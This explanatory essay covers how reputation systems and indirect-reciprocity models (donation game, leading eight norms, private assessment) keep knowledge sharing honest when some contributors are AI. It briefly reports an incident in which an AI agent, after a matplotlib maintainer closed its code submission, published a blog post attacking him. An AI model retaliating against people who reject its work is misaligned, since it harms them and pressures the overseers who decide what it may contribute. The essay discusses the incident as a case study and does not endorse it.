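# Reputation systems that keep knowledge sharing honest when some contributors are AI

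## Why sharing knowledge is a cooperation problem and how reputation might solve it

A reputation system is a set of rules a community uses to track how its members have behaved and decide how to treat them. Online encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites, open-source software projects and marketplaces all have such systems, which draw on scores, edit histories, reviews or the memory of regular members. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain that people need these systems because no one has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. AI systems now also help produce, check and curate that testimony.

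On Stack Overflow, volunteers answer strangers' programming questions and readers vote on the answers. One volunteer might spend an hour on a question, running the code and explaining that the obvious fix fails on an older version. Another user might paste the question into a chatbot and post the output within seconds without reading it. Both answers are polite and confident, and a reader in a hurry may well vote for whichever came first. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in 2022. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, moderators complained that such answers were often wrong, looked right and took almost no effort to produce, and that many of the people posting them had neither the expertise nor the willingness to check them. The ban still stood in July 2026, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) gives much the same reasons for it.

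Whoever runs the second account need not be malicious. But the volunteer spent an hour helping strangers, and the other poster may get the same credit without giving up anything. If that happens often enough, she has little reason to spend the hour.

### The donation game

Theorists study this kind of problem with the donation game. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out its standard form. Two members of a large population meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. For the volunteer, c is the hour she spent and b is the time her answer saves a reader. Each act of help leaves the pair better off by b − c, so a population of helpers does better than a population of refusers. In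 a single meeting, however, a donor does better by refusing, because she gets 0 instead of −c.

When the same two people meet repeatedly, the recipient can repay the donor directly, but strangers on a website seldom get the chance. Indirect reciprocity, the practice of helping those who have a record of helping others, lets third parties repay the donor instead. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, compares reputation to money that a person earns by helping one member of the group and spends on getting help from another.

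A simple calculation shows how this can reverse the incentive. Suppose a donor who refuses to help loses her good reputation, and that with probability q the next person who could help her knows this and refuses in turn. Refusing then spares her c but loses her qb on average, so she does better by helping when q is greater than c/b. If an answer takes one hour to write and saves its reader four, the next helper has to learn of a refusal and act on it more than one time in four. This calculation counts only one later meeting, whereas Glynatsi and colleagues follow players through many rounds and calculate how much more a player with a good reputation gains in the long run than a player with a bad one.

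The ratio c/b also limits how such a system can start, so reputation can maintain helping more easily than it can establish it. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) examined four common ways of judging donors and found that players who help only recipients with good reputations cannot take over a population of refusers if they make up less than c/b of it.

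### Rules for judging others

*Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines reputation as the set of evaluations that others hold about a person's qualities. Mathematical models usually reduce this to a single label, good or bad. In these models, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. An action rule determines that decision from the labels of both players. The usual rule is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and players who follow it are called discriminators. An assessment rule then gives the donor a new label based on the observed action and sometimes the labels of the people involved. Together, the two rules make a social norm. On a question-and-answer site, users apply an assessment rule when they vote, and a moderator applies an action rule when approving edits from high-scoring users with little scrutiny.

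Gossip here means any report about a third party's conduct or reputation, including star ratings and published reviews. Communities also differ in who keeps the record. Under public assessment, everybody shares one set of reputation labels, which *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens to a central authority that notes everyone's behavior. Under private assessment, each observer keeps a separate record, so one misperception can leave two observers disagreeing about a person. The disagreement spreads because they will also judge differently anyone who deals with that person. A score displayed beside a username is close to public assessment, while the opinion each maintainer of a software project holds of a contributor is a private one.

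Four norms recur in the literature. Discriminators act the same way under all four, but the norms differ in how observers label the donor afterwards.

| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
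| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The norms differ only in how they judge a donor whose recipient has a bad reputation. Image scoring requires the least information because an observer needs to see only what the donor did. But it suffers from what Sasaki and colleagues call the scoring dilemma. A discriminator who refuses to help a known free rider gets a bad label, and other discriminators who then refuse to help her get bad labels too. Even rare mistakes can start this chain and lead to widespread refusal to help.

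Simple standing and stern judging avoid the dilemma by letting a donor refuse a bad recipient without losing her good reputation. Both belong to the "leading eight", the norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found to sustain cooperation when reputations are public and errors are rare. Stern judging, named in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not she helps. All three norms require an observer to know the recipient's reputation before judging the donor, so a mistake about the recipient can lead to a mistake about the donor.

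### How reputations go wrong

Sometimes nobody observes an interaction. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, study populations in which players and observers do not always know the reputations they need. Players can exploit gaps in observation. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, describe "hypocrites" who help when many are watching and refuse when few are. An encyclopedia editor who takes care only on popular pages would be the equivalent.

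In an honest error, somebody sees the act but gets the label wrong, and nobody's interests affect which way the mistake goes. Glynatsi and colleagues give this a probability μ. If the norm prescribes a good label with probability R, the donor receives one with probability (1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R). With μ at 5%, one label in twenty is wrong on average, whether the donor deserves a good label or a bad one.

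*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) reports that when deceptive strategies were allowed into a model, players stopped agreeing on who was good, and cooperation collapsed as a result. In their review of simulations, Giardini and colleagues likewise find that reputation systems can survive a fixed rate of error but are vulnerable to strategic lying. A plausible reason is that liars choose their targets and timing to benefit themselves, so the false labels don't average out. Giardini and colleagues also point out that almost all models and experiments assume gossip is honest.

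One of the things a deceiver has to fake is the contribution itself. A post on the Python programming language's forum, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, described chatbot answers that had the form of a good answer but not necessarily the substance, and warned that accounts could use them to build trust and later exploit that trust to post spam.

Some shared knowledge is a report about someone else. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a code submission from an AI agent. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post.

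A deceiver can also inflate an answer's vote count by voting from several accounts or trading votes with friends. The answer may be sound, but it has fewer independent supporters than votes.

Finally, contributors can fake their identities. In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities to vote for itself, outvote others or escape a bad record. Contributors can also misrepresent whether they are human or AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a huge amount of activity by humans posing as AI.

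These targets need different defenses. Proof that every account belongs to a different person would stop someone from voting repeatedly through multiple accounts, but it wouldn't stop people from trading votes or posting wrong answers under their real names.

### Where the donation game fits badly

A donor in the donation game helps one recipient, whereas an answer on a public page helps everyone who finds it. Such knowledge is closer to a public good, and Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) model deceivers in those terms in *The evolution of deception*. The difference matters because players in the donation game can punish only by refusing to help, and a volunteer cannot withhold a public answer from one free rider without withholding it from everybody.

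*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to groups. Each player contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor R and shared equally among the players. For groups of three with R at 2, the paper found 656 stable combinations of norm and strategy that sustain cooperation. With R at 1.1, only 128 remained. In all of these, players contribute when everyone else in the group has a good reputation, but a player with a good reputation holds back when exactly one of the others has a bad one. If people followed this kind of rule literally on a site with a million readers, all contributions would stop. Punishment there has to take other forms, such as lost votes, slower reviews or loss of the right to post. Groups also face a danger that pairs do not. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population that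 starts with too few good reputations can get stuck in a state where almost everyone has a bad one.

The game also has only two actions, help and refuse, and an unchecked answer is neither. The poster gives up almost nothing instead of c, and the reader gets something that may be worthless or harmful instead of b. Yet the answer looks like help to an observer, so the poster earns a good label under all four norms in the table until somebody checks it. Not every such poster is cheating. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) attributes "mass incompetence" as well as mass defection to generative AI, though it also credits AI with fueling some useful contributions. A single good-or-bad label cannot distinguish a person who means well but gets things wrong from one who does not care.

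The game leaves out the time that checking takes, which Kuhle (2026) includes in *AI-Augmented Research*. Authors differ in reputation ρ, defined here as the probability that a paper of theirs is correct. A correct result is worth V to a reader and an incorrect one does damage D. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it, or spend time worth v verifying it and use it only if it is correct. Verifying beats ignoring when ρ exceeds v/V, and it beats trusting when ρ is below 1 − v/D. Suppose V is 1 and D is 2. When v is 0.2, readers ignore authors with ρ below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. When v is 0.5, they check only those between 0.5 and 0.75. When v reaches two thirds, they check no one and trust or ignore each paper based only on its author's reputation.

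Verification becomes harder in this model because writing takes less effort and more papers compete for the same attention. Reputation therefore has the most influence when people do the least checking to keep it accurate. Kuhle treats reputations as given, but in a working community they would presumably become outdated.

### What AI contributors change

The most obvious change is that AI makes it easy to produce contributions in large volume. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), writing a plausible paper or review used to take enough time and expertise that authorship was itself a sign of seriousness, and verification has not become easier to the same degree. AI can help with checking too, but in Kuhle's model readers check a wider range of authors only if the attention needed per check falls proportionally faster than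 the effort of writing. Checking remains a burden even when the output improves. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, saw few invented security reports but still received a high volume of accurate ones, often hundreds of lines long.

Fluent writing is much weaker evidence of effort than it used to be. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a large online labor platform that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool arrived, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that job proposals that took more effort tended to be better tailored before language models, but among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those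 that took more effort tended to be worse tailored. The employers in Cui and colleagues' study turned to work histories instead, which is sensible but gives workers more reason to fake them.

Copying can mislead a community even when nobody lies. Kuhle considers a summary that reports the majority view of a literature. Careful papers are each right with probability q, independently of one another, while papers that adopt the same AI's answer are all right or all wrong together. If the AI is wrong, the majority is still right as long as the AI-written share stays below 1 − 1/(2q), which is 37.5% for q = 0.8. Likewise, fifty favorable reviews from accounts that repeat one model's verdict provide about as much evidence as one review. Using different models may help less than expected, since a comparison that Kuhle cites found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave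 the same answer 60% of the time.

Easily created accounts undermine cooperation in the donation game most directly. Helping is worthwhile when q exceeds c/b, where q is the chance that a refusal or a fake is later held against the person responsible. Anyone who can drop a name and start again under another brings q close to zero. After the matplotlib episode, Shambaugh feared that one person could run a hundred agents that nobody could trace, although the operator in that episode did later come forward. A community can protect itself by distrusting all newcomers until they have proved themselves, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

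## Mathematical models with honest mistakes and one shared record

The simplest models assume that everyone consults the same record, nobody tampers with it, and labels are wrong only by accident. A norm that fails under these easy conditions is unlikely to work when some contributors cheat, so these models are a useful first test.

### From image scoring to the leading eight

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a score that rose by one point with every act of help and fell by one with every refusal. Each player had a strategy k and helped anyone whose score was at least k. Helping added b = 1 to the recipient's payoff and took c = 0.1 from the helper's. The simulated population had 100 players, and 125 random pairs met in each generation. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring.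 After 166 generations every player used k = 0, so they helped newcomers, who start at zero, and anyone else whose score wasn't negative.

This outcome did not last once Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations. When almost everyone has a good score, players who help indiscriminately do as well as discriminators, so they can become more common by chance. Refusers then take their help without returning it and spread until discriminators come back, and the cycle repeats. Cooperation was also less common in the larger population. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of a population of 20, but only 18% of a population of 100.

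Nowak and Sigmund noted the scoring dilemma that discriminators face, and Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein addressed it in 2001. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) summarizes the criticism that cooperation under image scoring depends on either very strong random drift or helping that reduces the helper's payoff only very slightly. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd added errors to the model and found that image scoring could no longer support indirect reciprocity. A standing norm, under which observers also consider who the recipient was, remained evolutionarily stable.

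In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) then searched every combination of a rule for judging donors and a rule for deciding whether to help. The observer's rule labels the donor good or bad in each of eight situations, which depend on the donor's current label, the recipient's label and the donor's action. The donor's rule chooses whether to help in each of four situations, which depend on the two labels. Of the 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 combinations, eight, known as the leading eight, proved crucial for sustaining cooperation.

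Glynatsi and colleagues sum up what the eight have in common in four principles:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor becomes good again by helping a good recipient.

These principles determine five of the eight judgments. The other three all concern bad recipients, and each of these judgments can be either "good" or "bad", which gives eight norms.

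| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
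| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor has a reason to help a bad recipient only if helping would restore her good reputation and refusing would not, as under L1 and L2.

Image scoring and shunning are missing from the table because they break the third principle by labeling a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient. People seem less sure of this principle than of the others. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, found that participants rated such refusals as neither good nor bad. Cooperation can still survive if a neutral judgment leaves the old label in place, because a good donor then stays good. Yamamoto and colleagues note that this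 pattern fits how observers judge under L1.

The differences among the eight matter most when information is scarce. In a model by Podder and colleagues, players in networks learned a stranger's reputation from the stranger's neighbors, who did not always know the latest label. When players copied successful strategies from anywhere in the population, L3 to L6 failed once fewer than a quarter of the neighbors were up to date, while the other four withstood poorer information. This may be because a free rider who refuses another free rider gets a good label under L3 to L6 but stays bad under the other four, as the table shows. Simple standing and stern judging, the two best-known members of the eight, both have this weakness.

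### When it pays to help

The stability condition that Glynatsi and colleagues derived in 2025 compares what a donor gives up now with what her reputation will bring her later. If she helps, she pays c and gets a good label with some probability. If she refuses, she pays nothing and gets a good label with some other, usually lower, probability. Let Δv be the long-run value of a good label, meaning how much more a player earns from now on if she starts with a good label instead of a bad one. Helping is then the better choice when

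[P(good label if she helps) − P(good label if she refuses)] × Δv > c.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if this inequality holds whenever its action rule prescribes help and is reversed whenever the rule prescribes refusal. The condition applies at any error rate, whereas much earlier work assumed that errors were vanishingly rare.

Δv is hard to find in general, but it is easy when observers ignore the donor's own past and donors help only good recipients. A player then keeps her label until her next turn as a donor, when she gets a new one that doesn't depend on the old. In each round she is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so the chance that she is a recipient at least once before that turn is 1/2, at least twice is 1/4, and so on. These chances add up to 1, which means that on average she is a recipient exactly once while the label lasts. She receives b each time if the label is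 good and nothing if it is bad, so Δv = b.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, and the community uses stern judging. A donor who helps a good recipient gets a good label with probability 0.95, against 0.05 if she refuses. Helping raises that probability by 1 − 2μ = 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, well above the cost of 1. With a bad recipient the probabilities are reversed, so she would lose 1 by helping and another 2.7 through her reputation. She therefore does best by following the norm, which is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

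The general condition for stern judging is (1 − 2μ)b > c, which holds in this example as long as fewer than one label in three is wrong. Replacing q with 1 − 2μ in the earlier rule of thumb, q > c/b, gives the same condition, so mislabeling weakens the incentive in the same way as failing to hear about a refusal.

The same calculation for the four common norms gives the following results. The last column, which the next part explains, assumes that everyone discriminates.

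| Norm | Net gain from helping a good recipient | Net gain from helping a bad recipient | Does it pay to discriminate? | Share of good labels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +1.7 | +1.7 | no | 50% |
| Simple standing | +1.7 | −1 | yes | 95% |
| Stern judging | +1.7 | −3.7 | yes | 95% |
| Shunning | +1.7 | −1 | yes | 50% |

Image scoring fails because the observer looks only at what the donor did, so helping raises the chance of a good label by 1 − 2μ whoever the recipient is. The donor should therefore help everyone if that gain is worth more than c, and no one if it is worth less. In the example, someone who helps a known free rider gives up 1 and gains 2.7. But once everybody does this, bad recipients get as much help as good ones, a good reputation is worth nothing, and refusers can spread. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations went through similar stages, although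 indiscriminate helpers spread only by chance there, whereas they have an advantage when labels are sometimes wrong.

One way around this is to forgive refusals at exactly the right rate. In the example, if observers gave 63% of refusers a good label before errors, the gain from helping would equal its cost, and a donor would do equally well by helping or refusing. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers. Nobody has a reason to deviate from them, but nothing drives out those who do. No real community knows b and c precisely enough to set the rate.

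A second solution may matter more for websites. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (2014), the failure depends on judging people by their last action alone, and image scoring can be stable if observers look at more than one action. A score on a question-and-answer site usually combines hundreds of contributions, so the case against simple scores is weaker there than the one-action model implies.

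Stern judging and simple standing have the same stability condition, since they differ only in how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient. Yet many earlier studies found stern judging the most successful of the leading eight in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is because players who deviate from it lose more. In the table, a soft-hearted donor who helps a bad recipient loses 1 under simple standing and 3.7 under stern judging.

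A different norm, L7, is the most tolerant of errors. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever she does. Bad labels therefore tend to last longer, which makes a good label worth more, about 3.15 in the example instead of 3.

Glynatsi and colleagues also allow for refusals that observers mistake for help, because defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did. If this happens with probability ε, stern judging and simple standing require (1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)b > c. This gives a rough idea of how many unchecked chatbot answers a community can tolerate, if pasting one counts as a refusal and ε is the chance that readers take it for real work. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, writing a careful answer is worthwhile until ε reaches 63%. If a careful answer takes twice as much effort, so that c = 2, the limit drops to 26%. The model treats ε as fixed, but people who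 fake answers on purpose can try to raise it.

### How many people keep a good name

A norm can be stable and still produce little cooperation. To see how much it produces, let h be the share of players with good labels. A donor meets a good recipient with probability h and a bad one with probability 1 − h. When observers ignore the donor's own past, h stops changing when

h = h × P(good label after meeting a good recipient) + (1 − h) × P(good label after meeting a bad recipient).

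Under stern judging, a discriminator is right both to help a good recipient and to refuse a bad one. Both probabilities are therefore 1 − μ, so h = 1 − μ, or 95% in the example. The other 5% have bad labels because of recent mistakes, and most of them regain good labels the next time they act as donors.

Under image scoring, the discriminator gets a good label with probability 1 − μ after helping a good recipient but only with probability μ after refusing a bad one. The equation becomes h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ, and its solution is h = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. A smaller error rate only slows the decline. If everyone starts out good and gets a new label at each step, the share of good labels falls to 74% after seven steps and 56% after twenty with an error rate of 5%. With an error rate of 0.5%, it is still 91% after twenty steps.

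Discriminators help only the good, so h is also the share of meetings in which somebody gets help. Shunning passes the stability test because helping a bad recipient lowers the donor's payoff by c and gains nothing, yet it leaves half the population with bad reputations, just as image scoring would if people kept discriminating. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude more generally that stable norms can support any level of cooperation. So a website can't conclude that its rules work just because loyal members follow them. It also has to check how many good contributors have bad reputations.

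### Groups and the shared pool

Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy for groups of three players who contribute to a common pool. They sum up the principle shared by the 128 most robust combinations as "all good, help; one bad, halt". For groups of two, this principle reduces to the leading eight. For groups of four, they found 2,048 successful combinations built on the same principle.

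One bad member must be enough to stop contributions, but the response to two can vary, because free riders are rare when they first appear in a cooperative population. A free rider will almost always be the only bad member of her group, so the norm has to stop her from benefiting there. Groups with two bad members are too uncommon to affect whether free riding is advantageous.

This strictness magnifies the effect of mistakes. When errors are rare, players in groups of three lose a fraction of about 3μₑ + 2μ_B of the maximum payoff, where μₑ is the chance that someone who means to contribute fails to, and μ_B is the chance that an observer wrongly gives someone a bad label. Each wrong label leads two other people to withhold their contributions. A failed contribution is itself lost, and the bad label that follows leads two other people to withhold theirs.

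The damage grows with the size of the group. If 2% of people have bad labels, a member of a group of three finds that everyone else has a good label 96% of the time. In a group of fifty, that falls to 37%.

A shared pool of knowledge therefore needs some other way to make reputation matter. One possibility is to judge people by what they add to the pool but reward them with individual favors, such as quick review of their code or help with their own questions. The stability inequality still applies, with c as the effort of contributing to the pool and b as the value of the favor. It doesn't include the benefit to the public, so an answer that saves ten thousand readers an afternoon gives its author no more reason to write it than one that saves ten, unless it also brings her a more valuable favor.

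Another option is to penalize bad members directly. Glynatsi and colleagues consider donors who can give up α to take β away from a bad recipient, much as a moderator spends time removing someone's right to post. When errors are rare and bad donors can redeem themselves by helping, this raises the value of a good label from b to b + β. But observers have to notice when a moderator merely ignores an offender, and think less of her for it. Otherwise, the site relies on her goodwill to give up α.

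In the pairwise model with errors, the share of good labels settles at the same level wherever it starts. Under the 12 group combinations where a population can get stuck, the outcome instead depends on whether that share starts above or below a tipping point. Under all 12, a bad player cannot recover in a group where both of the others are bad, and under the strictest of them she can recover only if both are good. When good reputations are rare, she is therefore hardly ever in a group where she can recover.

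The danger arises only when false bad labels are much more common than false good ones. Wei and colleagues demonstrated it with a 5% rate of false bad labels and a 0.01% rate of false good ones. In one set of combinations they examined more closely, there was no tipping point as long as false bad labels were at most about twenty times as common. A community that condemns contributors on slight suspicion of using AI, and almost never gives anyone the benefit of the doubt, would move closer to the dangerous ratios. Occasional undeserved good labels make free riders harder to identify, but they also help a population recover from the bad state.

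Wei and colleagues also tested which norm language models apply when they act as judges. Between September and December 2025, they described three-player situations to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether a player's action was acceptable, repeating each case 50 times. They labeled the actions X and Y so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the answers. When given only the rules of the game and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case. This norm is close to image scoring.

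Two other prompts gave the models more guidance. One summarized what the leading eight have in common. The other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding could sometimes be justified. Both made the models more willing to approve of withholding, especially when the other two players were both bad. When exactly one was bad, the case that matters most for stability, they approved in only a minority of runs.

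OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the question was whether an action was acceptable, which differs slightly from whether the player deserves a good reputation. A judge might also reasonably hesitate to approve of depriving a good member to punish a bad one. But a site that asked either model to rate its contributors without further instructions would have ended up with something close to image scoring, the norm that gives donors no reason to discriminate. The extra prompts had only a modest effect, which suggests that the site's designers would have had to spell out how to judge each case.

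### One record that nobody can corrupt

All these results depend on a single record that everyone shares and nobody can corrupt. Glynatsi and colleagues call the assumption that people agree about everyone's reputation "a strong idealization". When people disagree, a donor who refuses to help someone she considers bad will look like a free rider to an observer who considers that person good.

The assumption also limits which kinds of cheating the stability test covers. Since no individual can change how the community assigns labels, Glynatsi and colleagues test each norm only against players who follow one of the 15 other possible action rules. These players can refuse when they should help, or help when they should refuse, but their labels come from the same record, with the same error rate μ, as everyone else's. They can't vote for themselves, plant a false report about a competitor or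 come back under a new name.

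## Mathematical models in which observers disagree and gossip

Most communities have no single record that everyone accepts. Even where a site displays a score, regular members form their own opinions from what they happen to see. Models of private assessment allow for this by giving each person a separate list of reputations.

### How one disagreement spreads

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie maintain a software project, and all three have good reputations. Bob writes a careful reply to a newcomer. Charlie reads it properly and still thinks well of him, but Alice mistakes it for unchecked chatbot output and gives him a bad label. Later Bob asks for a review of his code, and Alice refuses. Her refusal is justified by her own labels, but Charlie sees her refuse someone he considers good. Under all of the leading eight norms, this earns a bad label, so he gives Alice one. When Alice next needs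 help, Charlie turns her down, and anyone who still thinks well of Alice now thinks less of Charlie.

All three apply the same norm, and only Alice made a mistake. Under stern judging, even help can spread the disagreement. If Charlie reviews Bob's code, Alice sees him helping someone she considers bad and lowers her opinion of him. Simple standing never penalizes help, so under that norm the disagreement spreads only through refusals.

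*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examines how the leading eight cope with such disagreements. The study is also a chapter of Schmid (2021), *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. It starts with a population in which everyone thinks well of everyone, except that one player considers one other player bad. If nobody makes another mistake, populations using L1, L2, L3 or L5 always return to full agreement, but those using L4, L6, L7 or L8 may split permanently into two camps that disagree about everyone. Under stern judging (L6) and judging (L8), the first disagreement causes one further refusal on average. In large populations, it usually causes none under four of the other norms.

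### The leading eight under private assessment

Throughout the main simulations, each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction, and observers mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5.

One set of simulations had a fixed population of 30 followers of a norm, 30 players who always helped and 30 who always refused, and measured what the followers thought of each group. In another set, 50 players could copy those who earned more and, on rare occasions, changed strategy at random. This set measured the share of time each strategy prevailed.

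| Norm | Followers who look good to other followers | Refusers who look good to followers | Time the norm prevails | Time refusers prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | 88% | 8% | 30% | 66% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 57% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 90% | 31% | 0.5% | 99% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
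| L7 (staying) | 86% | 5% | 24% | 70% |
| L8 (judging) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Stern judging is very successful with a shared record, but here it does no better than tossing a coin for each label. Under judging, everyone eventually looks bad to everyone else. Those who follow the rule then refuse all requests, so the 50% in the table involves no cooperation.

Simple standing fails indirectly. Its followers mostly think well of each other, and a lone refuser has less than a 0.1% chance of taking over. But a lone unconditional helper has a 9.8% chance, compared with 2% if payoffs made no difference. Once helpers have taken over, a lone refuser has a 67% chance of replacing them. Simple standing then has almost no chance of returning, because a refuser who turns down another refuser gets a good label. Under stern judging, a lone refuser has a 40% chance of taking over directly.

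Consistent standing is the only norm that usually prevails, but its followers often think badly of each other, and the population's cooperation rate rarely exceeds 65%. Its success also depends on the limited competition. When b is between 1.5 and 5, players can invade if they differ from it only in condemning a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient.

These results may be somewhat pessimistic because they rest on the assumption that nearly everyone follows the same strategy at any given time. When 1% to 10% of strategy changes were random, followers of L1 or L7 coexisted with unconditional helpers and cooperation was more common. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) also found stable mixtures of discriminators and unconditional helpers, although fewer norms sustained cooperation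 than with a shared record.

### Forgiveness and finer scores

Forgiveness, in the form of occasional undeserved good labels, helped populations recover in the group models with a shared record, but it makes matters worse with private lists. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* let followers of L1 give a good label 5% of the time when the norm called for a bad one. Refusers then looked good 13.9% of the time instead of 7.5%, and followers looked bad to each other slightly more often. In the evolutionary simulations, refusers prevailed 79% of the time, up from 66%.

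When an observer privately changes their opinion of someone, others cannot see it. If Alice forgives a free rider and then helps him, other observers may hold it against her. They may also hold it against her if she refuses to help someone they have forgiven without her knowledge.

Occasionally helping a bad recipient without changing his label causes less confusion because others can see the help. But it improved results only for L7, which prevailed 27% of the time instead of 24%. The best rate of such help for L7 was about 8%, and refusers still prevailed most of the time.

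Finer scores work much better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), each player keeps a score for every other player, for example from −5 to 5. The score rises by one after an action the player approves of and falls by one after an action they disapprove of. Anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good, and the norm then works as before. One mistaken disapproval lowers a score of 3 to 2, so that player still counts as good, and later observations will probably correct the score.

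With scores from −5 to 5, L1, L2 and L7 each prevailed more than 80% of the time, and the judging norm almost 70%. Cooperation reached nearly 90% under L1, L2 and L7, and stayed above 80% even when observers misread one action in ten. L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging, still lost to refusers. Schmid and colleagues conclude that private assessment calls for a fifth principle beyond the four that define the leading eight. A norm must not be "gullible", meaning that a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient must stay bad.

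Cooperation under the four successful norms peaked at an intermediate number of levels, because a long scale also protects players who no longer deserve their good scores. A player with a score of 5 loses her good label only when she refuses a sixth good recipient. That would suit accounts that build up trust to exploit it later. Adding levels to a short scale can also reduce a norm's success. When consistent standing moved from two levels to three, the share of time it prevailed fell from 89% to 46%. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same scale and the same cutoff, but on real sites one reader may use three stars to mean what another means by four.

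### Why opinions have to be correlated

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains why norms perform so differently with public and private records. It defines h as the probability that one player considers another good, and h_G as the probability that a second player considers the same person good if the first does. h_G is 1 with a shared record and equals h when opinions are independent, because Alice's opinion of Bob then doesn't help predict Charlie's.

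They prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Her reputation with Charlie depends on what he thinks of Bob, but her own opinion of Bob doesn't help her predict this, so she gains nothing by helping only those she considers good. From Charlie's point of view, she helps some fraction of the time, and the help she gets in return rises linearly with that fraction. If helping brings her more than she gives up, she should help everyone, and if it brings her less, she should help no one. When the two are equal, any behavior does equally well, as with the equalizer norms described earlier.

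For stern judging, the condition for helping a recipient whom the donor considers good simplifies to

(1 − 2μ)(2h_G − 1)b > c.

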